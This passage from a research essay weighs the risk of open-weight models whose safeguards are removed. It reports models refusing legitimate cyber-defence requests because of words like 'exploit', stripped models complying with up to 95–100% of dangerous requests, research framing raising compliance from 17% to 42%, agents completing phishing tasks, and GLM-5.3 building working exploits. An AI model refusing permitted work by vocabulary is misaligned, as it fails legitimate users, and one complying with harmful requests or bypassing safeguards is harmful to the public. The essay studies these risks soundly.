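Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, combined willingness and competence in a single number:

effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that a model answers. Accuracy is the model's score on a multiple-choice test of related background knowledge. The test questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The safety gap is the difference between this number for a stripped model and for the original.

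Researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights on biological weapons. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, while those without safeguards complied with up to 95%. At 95% compliance, multiplying compliance by accuracy would give the smallest model a score of 0.52 and the largest 0.81.

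The real difference between the largest and smallest models is probably greater, because guessing among four choices would get a quarter of the questions right. Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 55% becomes about 40%, and 85% becomes about 80%. By this measure, the largest model can answer twice as many questions as the smallest without guessing.

In their formula, Dombrowski and colleagues assume that a model is as good at answering dangerous requests as it is at a harmless test, and they acknowledge that this may make the result too high. Choosing the right answer from four is also much easier than explaining a procedure correctly, and someone still has to carry the procedure out. The score is useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.81 doesn't mean a user would succeed 81% of the time.

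The study also found that fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples typically made answers to ordinary trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, whereas abliteration left their quality about the same. So abliteration, which now takes less skill, also did less damage, at least on this test. A hundred trivia questions would not have revealed the kind of damage to mathematics that Young found in Yi-1.5-9B.

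Large models have the widest safety gap but are the hardest to edit and run. The team's toolkit could not remove the safeguards from the largest Llama even with eight H100 GPUs, so the researchers had to write separate code to fine-tune a compressed version. An unskilled person would have to rent such a model from a company. But small models keep improving, so the stripped models that fit on a home computer become more competent even if the stripping tools stay the same.

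### GLM-5.3 and working exploits

Hacking tests competence more directly than multiple-choice questions do, because an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) either works or doesn't. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI's open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own. They work at Anthropic, which had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier because that model could do the same.

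*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on a test that uses known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. On 100 harder tasks involving other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had solved none of these.

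An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day in an isolated test environment, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. This is the most worrying result where unskilled users are concerned, because the model did nearly all the work. But an expert chose the target, set up the environment and supervised the run. A beginner might have spent that hour on a target with no useful flaws, or on getting the model to run at all.

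Beginners may need less judgement for hacking than for biology or chemistry. An agent can run an exploit, see that it failed and try again, so the user doesn't have to know why earlier versions failed, whereas testing a laboratory procedure this way requires a laboratory.

Getting past a model's safeguards doesn't always require editing its weights. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using what they call "simple techniques" that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, six times the budget that Lermen and colleagues had for Llama 2 70B in 2023. That is cheap for a company that rents stripped models to thousands of customers, who don't need to know how the safeguards were removed.

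Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.AI's, so it benefits if people see open models as dangerous. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published its own assessment twelve days earlier. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. They add that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

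### Requests that ordinary models already answer

Removing refusals gives a user less if the original model would have helped anyway. Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts about terrorism to 27 models, according to *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), its press release for the benchmark that Hadley describes. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but the models as a group refused outright only 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, a model began with a refusal and then supplied the content.

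Presenting the same request as research, which anyone can think to do without downloading anything, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. A model with its safeguards removed complied at least twice as often as models did with the research wording. The advantage is real, but much smaller than it would be over a model that always refuses.

Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of all responses gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search would easily find. It did not publish that share separately for the two stripped models, so the 89% and 100% figures measure only how often those models complied. The benchmark was also easy for safeguards, because it used single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified. Models with their safeguards intact would probably comply more often with a user who kept trying, which would narrow the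 gap further.

An earlier experiment found even less of a gap. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70b Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) built an agent from an abliterated model, and it could complete harmful tasks such as phishing. But the unedited Llama 3.1 models also attempted most of the harmful tasks. Meta's safety training had evidently taught them to refuse in conversation but had little effect on how they behaved as agents. Newer models may refuse more reliably as agents, so applying the result to 2026 would require a new test.

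### How much of the risk is new

The Irish Times reported that Ethayarajh contrasted today's average person with the "more informed and persistent actor" who used to remove safeguards. Woodward objected to giving everybody models stripped of safeguards. Both claims are about how many people can get such a model, and neither man quantified what those people could then do.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argued for measuring marginal risk, the harm that open models make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found that the research of the time was too thin to establish this risk for most kinds of misuse. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in a report on open-weight models. It advised the government not to restrict them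 yet, but to gather evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

Arditi and his co-authors defended their method similarly, arguing that base models and cheap fine-tuning were already available. It is right to ask about marginal risk, but the answer depends on who the person is and what else they could have used. For someone who knows only chat apps and depends on finished copies, an easier tool matters mostly because other people strip more models, and do so sooner after release. If a good stripped copy of the same model is already online, one more tool makes almost no difference to them.

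The NTIA was also judging the models of 2024, and official testers have since found much more capable ones. The gap of four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute found between leading open and closed models in cyber capabilities had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

In July 2026, British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3 on 41 exploit tasks. It did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3 came only two months later, so an assessment of marginal risk can evidently go out of date within months. Anthropic's 410 attempts may be ten tries at each of the same 41 tasks, though the two teams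 may have defined success differently.

Recorded harm is the hardest evidence to interpret. Lambert pointed out that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, if any. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases of AI helping with terrorism or mass violence, linked to over 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools in general, so it is poor evidence about models whose safeguards have been removed.

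Easier removal also helps people with lawful reasons for removing safeguards, whom Weidmann and others have defended. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, all with legitimate requests. Models refused 12.2% overall, but 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. They therefore seem to have reacted more to vocabulary than to purpose.

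This is decent evidence that safeguards hinder defenders. However, the open-source model in the study refused only 6.6% of requests, while the most safety-focused model refused 19.5%. Removing the open-source model's safeguards would help a defender, but not much. Carleo and colleagues would have gained much more, since their largest model refused all their requests. The benefit to lawful users, like the danger, varies with the model and the job, and download counts don't measure either one.

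### What a trial with novices would need

In each of these studies, specialists removed the safeguards, wrote the requests or judged the answers, so none tested whether untrained people could do the whole job. A trial in which a few dozen volunteers used Heretic for an afternoon would show how many people can remove a model's safeguards, but finding out whether the model then helps them do anything would take a separate trial.

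Researchers could avoid harmful content in the removal trial by training a model to refuse questions about a harmless subject, such as chess. Volunteers would try to remove that refusal, and the researchers would then check whether the model answered chess questions correctly and still did well on other tasks. Chess refusals might be easier to remove than a developer's real safety training, so experts should first try the same tools on both.

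The volunteers should include people who use a command line at work and people who know only chat apps, because Weidmann's claim about Heretic covers only the first group. Some should use their own computers, since a borrowed data-centre GPU would hide one of the main obstacles. All of them should be free to search the web and ask a chatbot for help, as they would at home. The tools have done least to remove the need for judgement, so each volunteer could finish by comparing a sound model with a damaged one and saying which is which.

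The second trial would measure marginal risk. Researchers would randomly assign people to use a search engine alone, a search engine and the original model, or a search engine and a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. Everyone would attempt the same difficult but safe task, such as finding a flaw in a program written for the trial, and experts would mark the results without knowing which tools each person had used. The task would have to involve some requests that the original model refuses, because otherwise the stripped copy would offer no advantage.

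Neither trial would need to be very large to detect a big effect. If half of one group succeeded and four-fifths of the other, about 40 people in each group would usually be enough to tell the difference from chance. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more people. If none of 30 volunteers managed to strip a model, the true success rate could still be as high as 10%. A trial like this would probably underestimate what the most determined beginners can do, because volunteers may give up after an afternoon, while someone with a strong motive and several free weeks could keep trying.
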